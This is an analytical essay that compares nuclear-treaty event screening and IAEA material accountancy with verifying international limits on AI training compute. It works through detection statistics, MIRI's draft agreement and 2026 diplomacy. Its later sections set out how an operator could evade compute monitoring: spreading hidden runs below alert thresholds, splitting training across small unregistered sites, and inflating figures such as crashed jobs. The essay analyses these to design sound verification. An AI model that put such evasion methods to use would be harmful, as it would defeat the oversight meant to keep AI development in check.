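# Automated event screening in treaty verification as a model for monitoring AI compute

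## What event screening does and what a limit on AI training would need

Automated event screening uses computer programs to reduce a large stream of sensor data to a short list of items for people to examine. Treaty verifiers, the bodies that check whether states keep an agreement, depend on it because their instruments record far more data than any staff could look through. The nuclear-test-ban organisation in Vienna screens earth tremors this way, and nuclear inspectors apply related methods to camera footage from reactors and fuel stores. More recently, AI governance researchers have proposed international limits on training the largest AI models. A verifier of such a limit would similarly have to pick out a few forbidden computations from a great many permitted ones.

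Event screening usually follows the same steps. Sensors record a physical quantity, such as ground motion or light. An automatic detector compares the record with the normal background and raises an alert for anything that differs. An alert marks an item for further examination and is not an accusation. Another program may screen out events whose features fit a harmless cause. A trained analyst then reviews the remaining events and accepts, corrects or rejects the programs' results. Finally, governments or a body they have set up decide what the event means and whether to make a finding, a formal conclusion that a state has broken an obligation.

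### Three existing systems

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. It has not entered into force because several states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. Its monitoring network already operates, under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO). According to CTBTO's *Waveform data processing and analysis*, the International Data Centre (IDC) receives many gigabytes of seismic, underwater and atmospheric wave recordings every day, and a typical day includes more than 100 earthquakes. Software alone compiles the first lists of events, within hours. Analysts then review every event on the last of these lists, remove the false ones and search for any that the software missed. This review reduces the number of events by about half. The remaining events then go through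 automatic screening, and an event stays on the list of potentially suspicious ones if the screening is inconclusive. The member states judge for themselves whether an event was a nuclear test.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses checks called safeguards to verify that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material and facilities to the agency. Inspectors visit the sites, measure the material, attach seals to containers and leave cameras running between visits. In the European Union, Euratom inspectors do this work alongside them. Software helps inspectors find footage worth reviewing. If an inconsistency remains unexplained, it can be referred to the agency's 35-state Board of Governors, which can find a state in non-compliance and report it to the UN Security Council.

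Open-source imagery analysis is not carried out under a treaty. Researchers at universities and institutes buy or download commercial satellite pictures and search them for construction, excavation or unusual traffic, sometimes using image-recognition software. In 2021, researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California found about 120 missile silos under construction in the Chinese desert this way. No agreement forbade the silos, so the discovery did not reveal a violation, but it showed that people outside government can locate large installations that a state has not announced. The IAEA also employs its own satellite-image analysts.

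### What a limit on training would forbid

Compute is computing capacity used for AI, measured in operations or in numbers of specialised chips. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two numbers, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. A training run is the computation that produces or substantially changes an AI model by repeatedly adjusting the model's internal numbers (its weights) until its outputs improve. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. Inference is using a finished model, for example to answer a question.

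Proposals to limit AI training tend to restrict compute because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, and few companies can make them. MIRI's *Summary* of a 2024 report on verification, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, treats training compute as a useful but imperfect proxy for what a model can do. One weakness is that algorithms improve, so a limit fixed in FLOP permits more capable models each year unless the parties lower it. A more immediate difficulty for a verifier is that most chips used for inference can also be used for training, so counting them cannot confirm or refute an operator's claim that a data centre only serves customers.

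The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a Californian nonprofit whose staff believe that powerful AI built under current conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth. In 2025 its governance team drafted an international agreement to halt the development of superhuman AI until it can proceed safely. The agreement would require owners to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips. A coalition of states led by the United States and China would monitor the registered clusters to make sure that nobody used them for dangerous AI development. The coalition could check records of what the chips did, repeat a sample of the work on trusted machines, or measure outside signals such as power draw.

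MIRI's threshold of 16 H100s is low. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) gives their combined capacity as 15,840 trillion operations per second, or about 5 × 10²³ FLOP over a year at full speed. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which a cluster at MIRI's threshold would need 20 years to reach. But about 80 such clusters could reach it in three months if they cooperated without any loss of speed, and the 2025 draft had a gap in covering this case.

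The draft counted chips as one cluster if they stood in the same place, if the connections between their host machines carried more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if a network joined them for a common task. Training a model across many small sites over ordinary internet lines therefore already broke the rules, but it was hard to detect, because each site could stay below the registration threshold and the owner of one that inspectors discovered could deny any connection with the rest. In April 2026 MIRI added a rule that a cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast chip memory (the amount in 16 H100s) must also register. This prevents an evader from filling a small unregistered site with chips that have modest speed but a lot of memory. MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model this way and forces the evader to use five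 times as many sites. The estimate comes from a simulator that extrapolates published experiments to untested scales, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

Limits could also apply to what models can do instead of the compute used to train them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers agree on common limits to their models' capabilities and keep to them until they can better understand and monitor the models' behaviour. Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, supports the idea and asks how such limits would be measured and who would monitor compliance. Those questions are harder to answer for capabilities than for chips, because a verifier would have to test the model itself, and MIRI considers that capabilities are still advancing faster than the methods for testing them. Event screening would be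 more useful for a limit on compute, since large computations use electricity and occupy buildings.

### The diplomatic position in December 2026

As of 5 December 2026, no binding international agreement limits the size of AI training runs, and published accounts of this autumn's diplomacy do not mention negotiations for one. The EU's legally binding threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations imposes duties on the developer but does not cap the size of the run.

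In September, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). President Trump and President Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that both favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not gone into what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The most specific result was an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That understanding concerns how armed forces use finished models. It would not restrict training, and a system for monitoring compute could not verify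 it.

The two governments also differ on institutions. China does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). Before this month's G20 summit in Miami, Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026) reported that Washington intended to press member countries not to create new AI oversight bodies. An agreement like the one MIRI has drafted would need such a body, or at least a standing arrangement between the two governments that did the same job.

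Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the group to adopt a compact on AI. His principles include independent verification of AI development, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Of these initiatives, this comes closest to monitoring, but it is only a principle so far and contains no threshold. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) points out that Britain needs the support of the United States and China. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a one-page safety pact at the White House in late September that calls for internal controls and outside auditors. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) notes that the pact states no consequences for a company that ignores it.

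Anyone designing a screening system for compute therefore has to assume what a future agreement will prohibit. The examples that follow assume a ban on training runs above some size and a requirement to register large clusters.

### Why an accurate detector still raises mostly false alerts

A detector can make two kinds of error. A false positive is an alert that doesn't correspond to an event of the kind sought. A missed event is an event of that kind for which the detector raised no alert. How likely an alert is to indicate a real violation depends on how often each error happens and on the base rate, which is the share of all examined cases that are real violations.

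Suppose a verifier watches about 830 computing sites for a year, which gives roughly 10,000 site-months (one site observed for one month). Suppose 5 of those site-months contain a violation, and the detector catches 99% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of the other site-months.

- Of the 5 violations, the detector flags 4.95 on average.
- Of the 9,995 innocent site-months, it flags 1%, or about 100.
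- The verifier receives about 105 alerts, of which about 5 are real.

An alert from this detector is thus wrong about 95 times in 100, although the detector itself is right 99% of the time. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of violations that the detector catches and *f* the share of innocent cases that it flags, the share of alerts that are real is *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). With a small *b* the second term in the denominator swamps the first. The same detector gives very different results as the number of violations changes:

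| Violations in 10,000 site-months | Alerts | Real alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 105 | 5 | 5% |
| 50 | 149 | 50 | 33% |
| 500 | 590 | 495 | 84% |

A treaty that works well belongs near the top of the table. If every state complies, the verifier's staff will spend years examining alerts that are all false.

One remedy is a stricter detector. For half of the alerts to be real in the example with 5 violations, the false-flag rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.05% while the detector still caught the same share of violations. That is rarely possible, because raising the alert threshold normally makes a detector miss more real events.

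The other remedy is a second stage. About 105 alerts a year is two a week, which a small staff can examine. If this review also keeps 99% of real violations and wrongly passes 1% of the rest, about 6 cases remain at the end of the year, of which 5 are real. The second stage slightly raises the chance of missing a violation, since each one now has to pass two tests. The calculation assumes the two stages make mistakes independently. Suppose the first stage flags a site because a lawful scientific simulation draws power much as a training run does. An analyst looking at the same power readings may well make the same mistake, and the second stage then removes far fewer than 99 in 100 of the false positives. An analyst who can ask the operator for records, or send someone to the site, has evidence that the detector did not have.

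### Declared and undeclared sites

A verifier has two tasks, and a method that suits one may be useless for the other. The first is to check declared sites, which are the facilities a state has reported. The verifier knows where each site is, can learn what its normal operation looks like, and may have the right to install instruments inside. The operator can explain an alert. The example above, with its fixed list of sites, illustrates this task.

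The second is to find undeclared sites, which a state should have reported and did not, so there is no list to work from. Suppose that 5 secret clusters stand among a million industrial buildings, and that a search method is as accurate as the detector above, which is optimistic for a method that works from outside. It would flag the 5 clusters and about 10,000 other buildings, so about one alert in 2,000 would be real. Nobody can send inspectors to 10,000 buildings in foreign countries on that basis.

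The nuclear systems differ in how much they deal with declared and undeclared sites. Most routine IAEA work concerns declared sites, though the agency gave much more attention to undeclared ones after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors uncovered a secret Iraqi enrichment programme. Satellite-image analysts do much of their most useful work on undeclared sites. The test ban permits no nuclear explosions anywhere, so it has no declared sites to check and its network has to cover the whole planet. It can do so because an underground explosion sends waves through the Earth to instruments thousands of kilometres away. A training run produces no comparable signal, since it draws electricity and gives off heat as any other large computing job does.

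MIRI relies mainly on other means to deal with undeclared clusters. The parties would locate and track a very large percentage of existing AI chips when the agreement began, protect and reward whistleblowers, and allow the United States and China to demand inspections of suspicious places. MIRI argues that a secret network of tens of thousands of small sites would need so many technicians that no state could count on all of them to keep silent. The argument is plausible for a network of that size, but it depends on how complete the first count of chips is. If the world's stock were 10 million H100s and the count missed 1% of them, 100,000 chips would remain outside the system, enough for 6,250 clusters of 16 chips, each too small to require registration on its own.

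## Setting the quantity to detect and the error rates to accept

A 1% gap in a count of AI chips is dangerous only if the missing chips could carry out a forbidden training run. A verifier therefore has to decide in advance how large a violation it must catch, how often it can accept missing one, and how many false alarms it will tolerate. The IAEA had to make the same decisions for nuclear material in the 1970s.

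### Four numbers for nuclear safeguards

The model text for safeguards agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which dates from 1972, gives their objective as the timely detection of any diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material. Diversion means taking material out of declared peaceful use. The text does not define "timely" or "significant". The IAEA left that to the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation (SAGSI), a panel of outside experts that dates from 1975. The panel identified four quantities and proposed values for them in 1977, as Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, recounts:

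- The significant quantity is the approximate amount of material from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture.
- The detection time is how long inspectors have to notice a diversion.
- The detection probability is the chance that they notice a diversion of a given size. It equals one minus the chance of a missed event.
- The false alarm probability is the chance that the statistics point to missing material when nobody has diverted any.

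The IAEA (2022) gives the current significant quantities in its *Safeguards Glossary*, together with estimates of how long a prepared state would need to turn each material into bomb components:

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| The same, as oxides or other pure compounds | as above | 1–3 weeks |
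| The same, in used reactor fuel | as above | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

Conversion times matter because an alert needs to arrive before a state has built its bomb. The glossary's previous edition (IAEA, 2002) set detection goals of one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in used fuel, and one year for low-enriched uranium. The 2022 edition treats detection time more loosely, as an estimate that helps inspectors plan how often to visit.

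*Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) reports that SAGSI recommended at least a 90 to 95% chance of detection and a false alarm rate below 5%. The 2022 glossary lists 90%, 50% and 20% as the usual high, medium and low detection probabilities for planning samples, and gives 1% as an example of a false alarm probability.

SAGSI, which could only advise, described its values as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, and the agency accepted them as such. If the values had been binding, the IAEA would have had to declare some large plants impossible to safeguard, because inspectors could not meet them everywhere. As guidelines, they are used to measure the agency's performance. In 2000 the agency fully met its quantity goal at 88% of the 276 facilities holding material that a state could use directly in a weapon, and partly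 met it at another 7%, according to FDD (2017), a Washington research institute. Cochran adds that tight budgets and resistance from member states keep inspections less frequent than the timeliness goals imply.

Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argues that the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are about eight times too high. His organisation estimates that a technically advanced state could make a one-kiloton bomb from 1 kg of plutonium, and that a less advanced state would need 6 kg for a 20-kiloton bomb. He also points out that a one-month detection goal is longer than the 7 to 10 days a state would need to shape metal it already had, and still too short for diplomacy to stop it. A lower significant quantity would matter at small facilities, but at the largest ones inspectors cannot reliably detect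 the loss of even 8 kg by accounting alone.

### Material accountancy

Accountancy compares the amount of material that a plant should contain with the amount that people measure there. The difference is the material unaccounted for, or MUF. The IAEA's formula is

MUF = (*PB* + *X* − *Y*) − *PE*

where *PB* is the physical inventory at the start of the period, *X* is everything that came in, *Y* is everything that went out and *PE* is the physical inventory at the end. A plant that starts with 100 kg, receives 500 kg, ships 480 kg and finds 115 kg at the end has a MUF of 5 kg.

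In a store of fuel assemblies, MUF should be zero because staff can count the items. A nonzero MUF means that somebody has made a mistake or removed something. Plants that process powders, liquids or gases rarely have a MUF of zero, because material sticks to the inside of equipment or ends up in waste that is hard to measure, and every weighing and chemical analysis has some error.

Inspectors therefore compare MUF with its standard error, *σ*, which describes how far the result would typically be from zero if nothing were missing. When the errors in the four terms are independent, *σ* is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. Bonner, Burr and colleagues (2017) explain in *Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards* that analysts must estimate random and systematic errors separately because the two add up differently. Suppose a plant weighs 100 containers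 with an error of 1 kg each. If the errors are random, they partly cancel and the total is off by about 10 kg. If the scale always reads 1 kg too high, the total is off by 100 kg, and weighing everything again on the same scale does not help.

The test for a loss is one-sided, since a violator removes material and does not add it. With a false alarm probability of 5%, the inspectors raise an alert when MUF exceeds 1.645*σ*. If somebody has removed an amount *M*, the chance of an alert is

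*p* = Φ(*M*/*σ* − 1.645)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the share of a bell curve lying below a given point. Detection reaches 95% when *M* is 3.29*σ*, twice the alert threshold. With a false alarm probability of 1%, the alert threshold rises to 2.33*σ* and the loss that inspectors catch 95% of the time rises to 3.97*σ*.

### Why a large plant defeats the test

A reprocessing plant dissolves used reactor fuel and separates the plutonium. The IAEA expects a standard error of about 1% of the plutonium passing through such a plant. In 1990, Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology applied this figure to the Rokkasho plant in Japan, designed for 800 tonnes of fuel a year. He calculated that with one inventory a year, a diversion would have to reach 246 kg of plutonium, or more than 30 significant quantities, before inspectors could detect it with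 95% confidence. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) reviews the calculation. The IAEA's 2022 glossary still gives 1%.

Miller's result implies a throughput of roughly 7,500 kg of plutonium a year and a standard error of 75 kg. If a state removed 8 kg over the year, the chance of an alert would be about 6%, compared with 5% if nothing were missing.

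Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, argues that inspectors should accept more false alarms to catch more diversions, much as travellers accept them at airport security. But he later wrote with Kuperman and colleagues that frequent false alarms interrupt production and may lead operators to ignore them or switch the system off. At a plant like Rokkasho, accepting more false alarms would hardly help, because with a false alarm probability of 20%, the chance of an alert after a loss of 8 kg would be only 23%.

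More frequent inventories are more promising. In a single week the plant would process about 144 kg of plutonium, and 1% of that is 1.4 kg, so the sudden loss of 8 kg would stand out. This calculation leaves out the error in measuring the material inside the plant. Kuperman and colleagues note that a full inventory of a large plant takes about a week, which would leave no time for production. Near-real-time accountancy avoids the shutdown by measuring material in the pipes and tanks while the plant runs, but those measurements are less accurate. A patient violator could also take the 8 kg over a year, at about 150 grams a week.

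For a time the IAEA judged large plants by a looser standard, the accountancy verification goal, which was based on what its instruments could detect. The agency's 1991 criteria no longer mention this goal. Some observers think dropping it tightened standards. Lyman suspects that dropping it also hid how poorly accountancy performed.

### What inspectors add

Besides accountancy, the IAEA uses seals and cameras, and its inspectors check that a plant's pipes match the design the state submitted. A diverter therefore has to evade these measures as well as the statistical tests. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a study for the US Congress, concludes that judging safeguards by measurement precision alone underestimates them. It also says that the contribution of the other methods is very difficult to quantify, so nobody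 can reliably add it to the 6%.

When MUF remains unexplained, inspectors can ask for better evidence. At a plutonium fuel plant at Tokai in Japan, powder built up inside the gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets where staff handled it. By 1994 the unaccounted material had reached about 69 kg. The operator could measure the powder in place, but with an uncertainty of about 15%, or some 10 kg, so the IAEA could not rule out with 95% confidence that a significant quantity was gone. The IAEA asked the operator to cut the gloveboxes open and analyse the contents directly. The operator resisted until an American advocacy group made the discrepancy public. The operator then spent $100 million on cleaning and new equipment, and announced in November 1996 that less than 10 kg remained unaccounted for. Inspectors had known what evidence they needed, but getting it took more than two years.

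Accountancy has also caught a large loss that other systems missed. At the Thorp plant in Britain, a broken pipe leaked liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium into the building. The first sign came from the safeguards staff's accounts in March 2005, when several of the plant's safety indicators were faulty. By then the leak had lasted about eight months, far longer than the one-month goal.

### The same test for computing

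An agreement on AI training could use both kinds of nuclear accounting. Chips are countable items, so the operator of a declared site should be able to account for every one. A verifier can only estimate the total number of operations the chips perform, as with the amount of plutonium in a tank of solution.

Counting chips is the easier task. The IAEA's sampling formula gives the number of items to check as

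*n* = *N*(1 − *β*^(1/*D*))

where *N* is the number of items, *D* the number that a violator must remove to reach the goal, and *β* the acceptable chance of missing all of them. Assume a site with 100,000 chips in 12,500 servers, each chip about as fast as an H100 at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and working at 40% of that speed. A secret run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days would need about 3,200 of the chips, or 402 servers. If the operator moved those servers to a hidden building, an inspector who checked only 72 randomly chosen servers would have a 90% chance of selecting a missing one. This assumes that the operator cannot substitute convincing dummies.

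A violator would do better to leave the chips where they are and use some of their time. To detect this, the verifier would estimate the operations that the site performed, perhaps from its electricity use, and subtract those that the declared jobs explain. The remainder corresponds to MUF. The inputs below are assumptions chosen for illustration, and the standard error is the most uncertain of them:

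| Input | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Chips at one declared site | 100,000 |
| Speed of each chip | 10¹⁵ FLOP per second |
| Share of that speed achieved | 40% |
| Accounting period | 90 days |
| Standard error of the unexplained remainder | 3% of the site's total |
| False alarm probability | 5% |
| Smallest forbidden run | 10²⁵ FLOP |

The site performs 100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds, or about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The standard error is 3% of this, or 9.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the verifier raises an alert when the unexplained remainder exceeds 1.645 standard errors, or about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP is 1.07 standard errors, so the chance of detecting it is Φ(1.07 − 1.645), or about 28%. A run would have to be about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the chance to reach 95%.

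| Standard error | Chance of catching a hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP | Size of run caught 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16% | 5.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 3% | 28% | 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 1% | 94% | 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

A verifier that measured computing as well as the IAEA expects to measure plutonium would therefore nearly reach SAGSI's goal at this site. Detection gets harder as the site gets larger, as it does at Rokkasho. At a smaller site with 10,000 chips and the same 3% error, a hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP would use a third of the capacity, and the test would almost certainly catch it. Quarterly tests at 50 sites would also produce about ten false positives a year, before any further review filters them.

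Better measurement would reduce some of the error. The power used per operation varies between jobs, because a chip still draws electricity while it waits for data. A verifier could reduce this systematic error by running known jobs on the site's own machines and recording the power they use. Tamper-resistant counters on the chips would measure operations more directly, if the parties trusted them.

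Separate meters for each hall would also help, provided their errors are independent. With ten halls of 10,000 chips each and a 3% error in every hall, random errors would partly cancel, reducing the standard error for the whole site to just under 1%. The chance of catching the run would rise from 28% to about 96%, even if the operator spread it evenly over all the halls. If every meter had the same bias, the chance would remain 28%. It is therefore worth buying meters from different manufacturers and calibrating them separately.

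Better meters would not detect false declarations. An operator could report a forbidden run as serving customers, and the account would still balance. Similarly, someone who diverts nuclear material can leave the books unchanged, and inspectors can discover the loss only by measuring the containers themselves. A compute verifier would have to repeat some of the declared jobs and compare the results.

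### Violators who choose how to cheat

The IDC's software is tuned to weigh missed events against false ones at a fixed ratio. This is reasonable for detecting earthquakes, which do not adapt to the instruments that record them, but a state that plans to break an agreement can study the test and choose the method and timing it is least likely to catch. Rudolf Avenhaus and Morton Canty, who applied game theory to safeguards in *Compliance Quantified* (1996), therefore judge a test by its chance of detecting the violator's best plan.

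Suppose that in the computing example the verifier closes the account every month, errors are independent from month to month, and the chance of any false alarm in the quarter must stay at 5%. Testing each month separately then requires an alert threshold of 2.12 standard errors for each test, compared with 1.645 for a single test on the three-month total.

| Violator's plan for 10²⁵ FLOP | Three monthly tests | One test on the total |
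|---|---|---|
| All in one month | 87% | 58% |
| Spread evenly over three months | 38% | 58% |

The monthly tests do better against a violator in a hurry. But a violator who knows about them will spread the work out, and the chance of detection drops to 38%. The test on the total catches 58% whatever the schedule. For a fixed total loss, inspection-game theory generally favours such cumulative tests, because the violator gains nothing by rearranging the timing. (The 58% is higher than the earlier 28% only because independent monthly errors partly cancel.)

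A cumulative test gives its result only at the end of the quarter, when the model may already be finished. A verifier that wants early warning could run both kinds of test and divide the 5% between them, accepting a somewhat lower chance of detection from each. No fixed period can stop a violator who is willing to wait. The Office of Technology Assessment makes this point about nuclear material, and adds that delaying a violator is still useful. Delay might be less useful for AI, because algorithms keep improving while the violator waits.

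Inspection games also show that the detection probability needed to deter cheating depends on what a state stands to gain and lose. Suppose a state gains *g* from an undetected violation and loses *c* if it is caught. Leaving aside the small losses that false alarms cause honest states, a state does not gain on average by cheating if the detection probability is at least *g*/(*g* + *c*). A 28% chance of detection is enough to deter a state that would lose at least 2.6 times as much as it could gain. If the gain were ten times the loss, the verifier would need a 91% chance. The gain might well be that large relative to the loss for a government that expected a secret model to give it a lasting military advantage. Negotiators can agree on stronger penalties as well as pay for better meters, though a penalty deters only if the other parties are likely to impose it.

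### Whether to publish the threshold

An operator who knows the published threshold could plan a hidden run just below it, but could not be sure of avoiding an alert. The unexplained remainder includes measurement error, which the operator cannot predict if the verifier takes the measurements. In the computing example, an alert requires an unexplained remainder of 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a hidden run of exactly that size has a 50% chance of causing one. To keep the chance down to 10%, the operator would have to stay below about 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the quarter, a third of the smallest forbidden run.

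The objection is stronger over a longer period. Four quarters at that rate would yield 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough for a forbidden run, yet each quarterly test would be only slightly more likely to raise an alert than if the operator were honest. A verifier would have to add up the unexplained remainders across quarters and test the running total. Even then, a single test at the end of the year would catch this plan only about 18% of the time, assuming an independent 3% error in each quarter and a 5% false alarm probability. Reducing measurement error would improve detection much more than secrecy would.

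Publishing the threshold is more dangerous when the operator supplies the measurements. An operator who sees the remainder before reporting it can adjust other entries until it falls below the threshold. Nuclear inspectors call these entries MUF tuners, and a typical one is an exaggerated figure for discarded waste. A computing operator could exaggerate the number of crashed jobs, which consume operations and leave no useful result. Hiding the threshold would give limited protection, since anyone who knows the standard error and the false alarm probability can calculate it. The verifier needs its own measurements and must check the entries that are easiest to inflate.

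Publishing the rules also has advantages. States are unlikely to accept a test without knowing how often it would wrongly flag them, and a visible commitment to inspect can deter violations. The IAEA publishes its statistical methods but keeps each state's detailed inspection plan internal. At fuel fabrication plants, operators submit data almost as the work happens and inspectors arrive at short notice on randomly chosen days, so operators must commit to a record before knowing whether anyone will check it. A compute verifier could similarly ask for daily job records and choose afterwards which jobs to repeat.

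## Turning seismic signals into a reviewed list of events

The CTBTO has no operator's accounts to compare with its measurements, so the IDC has to work out which events took place from its recordings of ground motion, underwater sound and infrasound (very low-frequency sound in the air). By the end of 2025, 293 of the network's 321 planned stations were installed and certified, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Seismic stations detect most of the events on the IDC's lists.

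### Detecting signals at one station

Software first processes each station's signal separately. It keeps two running averages of the signal's strength, one over a short time and one over a much longer time, and divides the first by the second. While nothing happens, the ratio stays close to 1. If the ground usually moves by 2 nanometres and suddenly moves by 10, the short average rises well before the long one, and the ratio climbs towards 5. When the ratio passes a fixed threshold, the software records an arrival, which is a signal that may have come from an event. A noisy station has a high long-term average, so a wave must be stronger to be recorded as an arrival there.

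Passing traffic can also trigger a detection. The shaking that follows a strong wave, known as its coda, can do the same because it fades unevenly and has smaller peaks of its own. *NET-VISA* (Arora, Russell and Sudderth, 2013) puts coda at up to half of all arrivals, and false detections of every kind at up to 90%.

For each arrival, the software measures the time, strength, direction and slowness. Slowness depends on how steeply the wave came up through the ground, so it gives a rough distance to the source. The software then assigns a wave type. The most useful type is the P-wave, a compression wave that travels fastest and so arrives first.

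### Combining signals into events

Another program then groups arrivals at different stations by event. A P-wave takes about 6 minutes to reach a station 3,000 km away, 9 minutes to reach one at 6,000 km and 12 minutes to reach one at 9,000 km. Three arrivals with these delays, each from the right direction, suggest an event at a particular place and time. Grouping them is hard because waves from one event are often still travelling when the next one happens, and because most arrivals are noise.

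The IDC's program for this step, Global Association, dates from the 1990s and ran with only minor changes after 2001. It divides the Earth's surface into cells and, for each one, looks for combinations of arrivals that an event there could have caused. It then removes the combinations that overlap or repeat each other.

According to the CTBTO, the program runs three times. The first list is ready within an hour and uses data from the primary seismic stations, which transmit continuously, and from underwater stations. The IDC's computers then request recordings from auxiliary seismic stations for the times when signals from the listed events should have reached them. The second list, at four hours, adds these recordings and infrasound data, which come later because infrasound travels more slowly. The third, at six hours, adds any late data and is the automatic list that analysts review.

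Besides discarding false events, analysts add signals that the software missed and correct the locations. They also correct cases where the software has mixed the signals of two events or split one event into two, as sometimes happens. Finding events the software missed entirely is also their job, and the IDC calls this search scanning.

Much of the analysts' work is correcting events that the software got broadly right. *Assessment of the impact of interactive analysis on Primary Array Seismic stations* (Alamneh, Qorbani Chegeni and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2023 analysts changed the wave type of 33% of the signals and the arrival time of 42%, removed 14% and added 21%. An automatic event can therefore count as correct even if an analyst has changed much of it.

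### The error counts for October 2002

Gauthier's *Preliminary Analysis of the International Data Centre Pipeline* (2009), written for Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, traces 26 days of data through this process. At that time, the second list took about 6 hours and the third about 12.

| Stage, 2–27 October 2002 | Number |
|---|---|
| Arrivals detected at all stations | 264,676 |
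| Arrivals used in the automatic list | 27,779 |
| Events on the automatic list | 3,758 |
| Automatic events that analysts rejected | 2,052 |
| Automatic events that analysts kept | 1,706 |
| Events that analysts added | 240 |
| Events in the reviewed bulletin | 1,946 |

Analysts judged the 3,758 automatic events case by case, kept 1,706 (45%) as correct, and rejected the rest. Those 1,706 made up 88% of the 1,946 events in the reviewed bulletin, so the software had missed the other 12%.

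For 71 of the added events, the software had detected at least some of the signals but assigned them to the wrong event, usually because two events happened close together. Counting these as found would raise the share of events found from 88% to 91%. Gauthier points out that a state could try to hide a nuclear test by timing it to coincide with an earthquake, so this kind of error is more serious than its frequency suggests. The other 169 events were entirely new. Their signals typically stood out from the noise at least as clearly as those of the events the software had found, so faintness does not explain why it missed them.

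Data from the auxiliary stations improved the list between its first and third versions, helping to remove more than 300 false events and saving analysts from building more than 340 real ones by hand.

Gauthier also tried a simple filter based on the number of stations that had recorded an event and the average strength of its signals relative to noise. On 33 further events, it separated the 17 real ones from the 16 false ones without a mistake, but with so few events the true error rate could still be as high as 9% at the 95% confidence level. The result also depended closely on the cutoff, which accepted events that scored at least 0.75. The lowest-scoring real event scored exactly 0.75, and a false one scored 0.74. A cutoff of 0.70 would have let through six of the 16 false events. Gauthier considered it premature to use the filter in operations.

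The events on these lists are earthquakes, mine blasts and anything else that shook the ground strongly enough. No state is known to have tested a nuclear weapon in October 2002, so if the aim was to find nuclear tests, all 3,758 alerts were false positives. The IDC can measure its error rates only because analysts had about 75 confirmed events a day to compare with the software's list. A compute verifier would need a harmless event that happens about as often. Large declared training runs might work, if there were enough of them.

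### What an event needs to enter the reviewed bulletin

Some of the 2,052 rejected events may have been real. To enter the reviewed bulletin, an event must meet the event definition criteria, which are minimum requirements for the evidence. The most important is that at least three primary seismic stations recorded the event's first waves. Analysts keep confirmed events that fall short of the criteria in a longer list, the Late Event Bulletin (LEB).

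The criteria come from an international trial of the monitoring network in the 1990s. They were meant to limit the load on analysts and computers, according to Nikolova and Spiliopoulos (2023) of Geoscience Australia. Some limit is necessary because earthquakes become about ten times more numerous with each one-unit drop in magnitude. But the criteria kept 26% of the events that analysts had confirmed out of the reviewed bulletin in 2022, up from 4% in 2002. Nikolova and Spiliopoulos found that this share rose as the number of stations grew, and they argue that the IDC now has enough experience to revise the criteria.

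Analysts confirmed 1,019,870 events from 2000 to 2024, of which 815,005 entered the reviewed bulletin (Ali and Alamneh, 2025, *Evaluating the Contribution of Scanning Processes to the International Data Centre*). About one confirmed event in five was therefore too poorly recorded to qualify.

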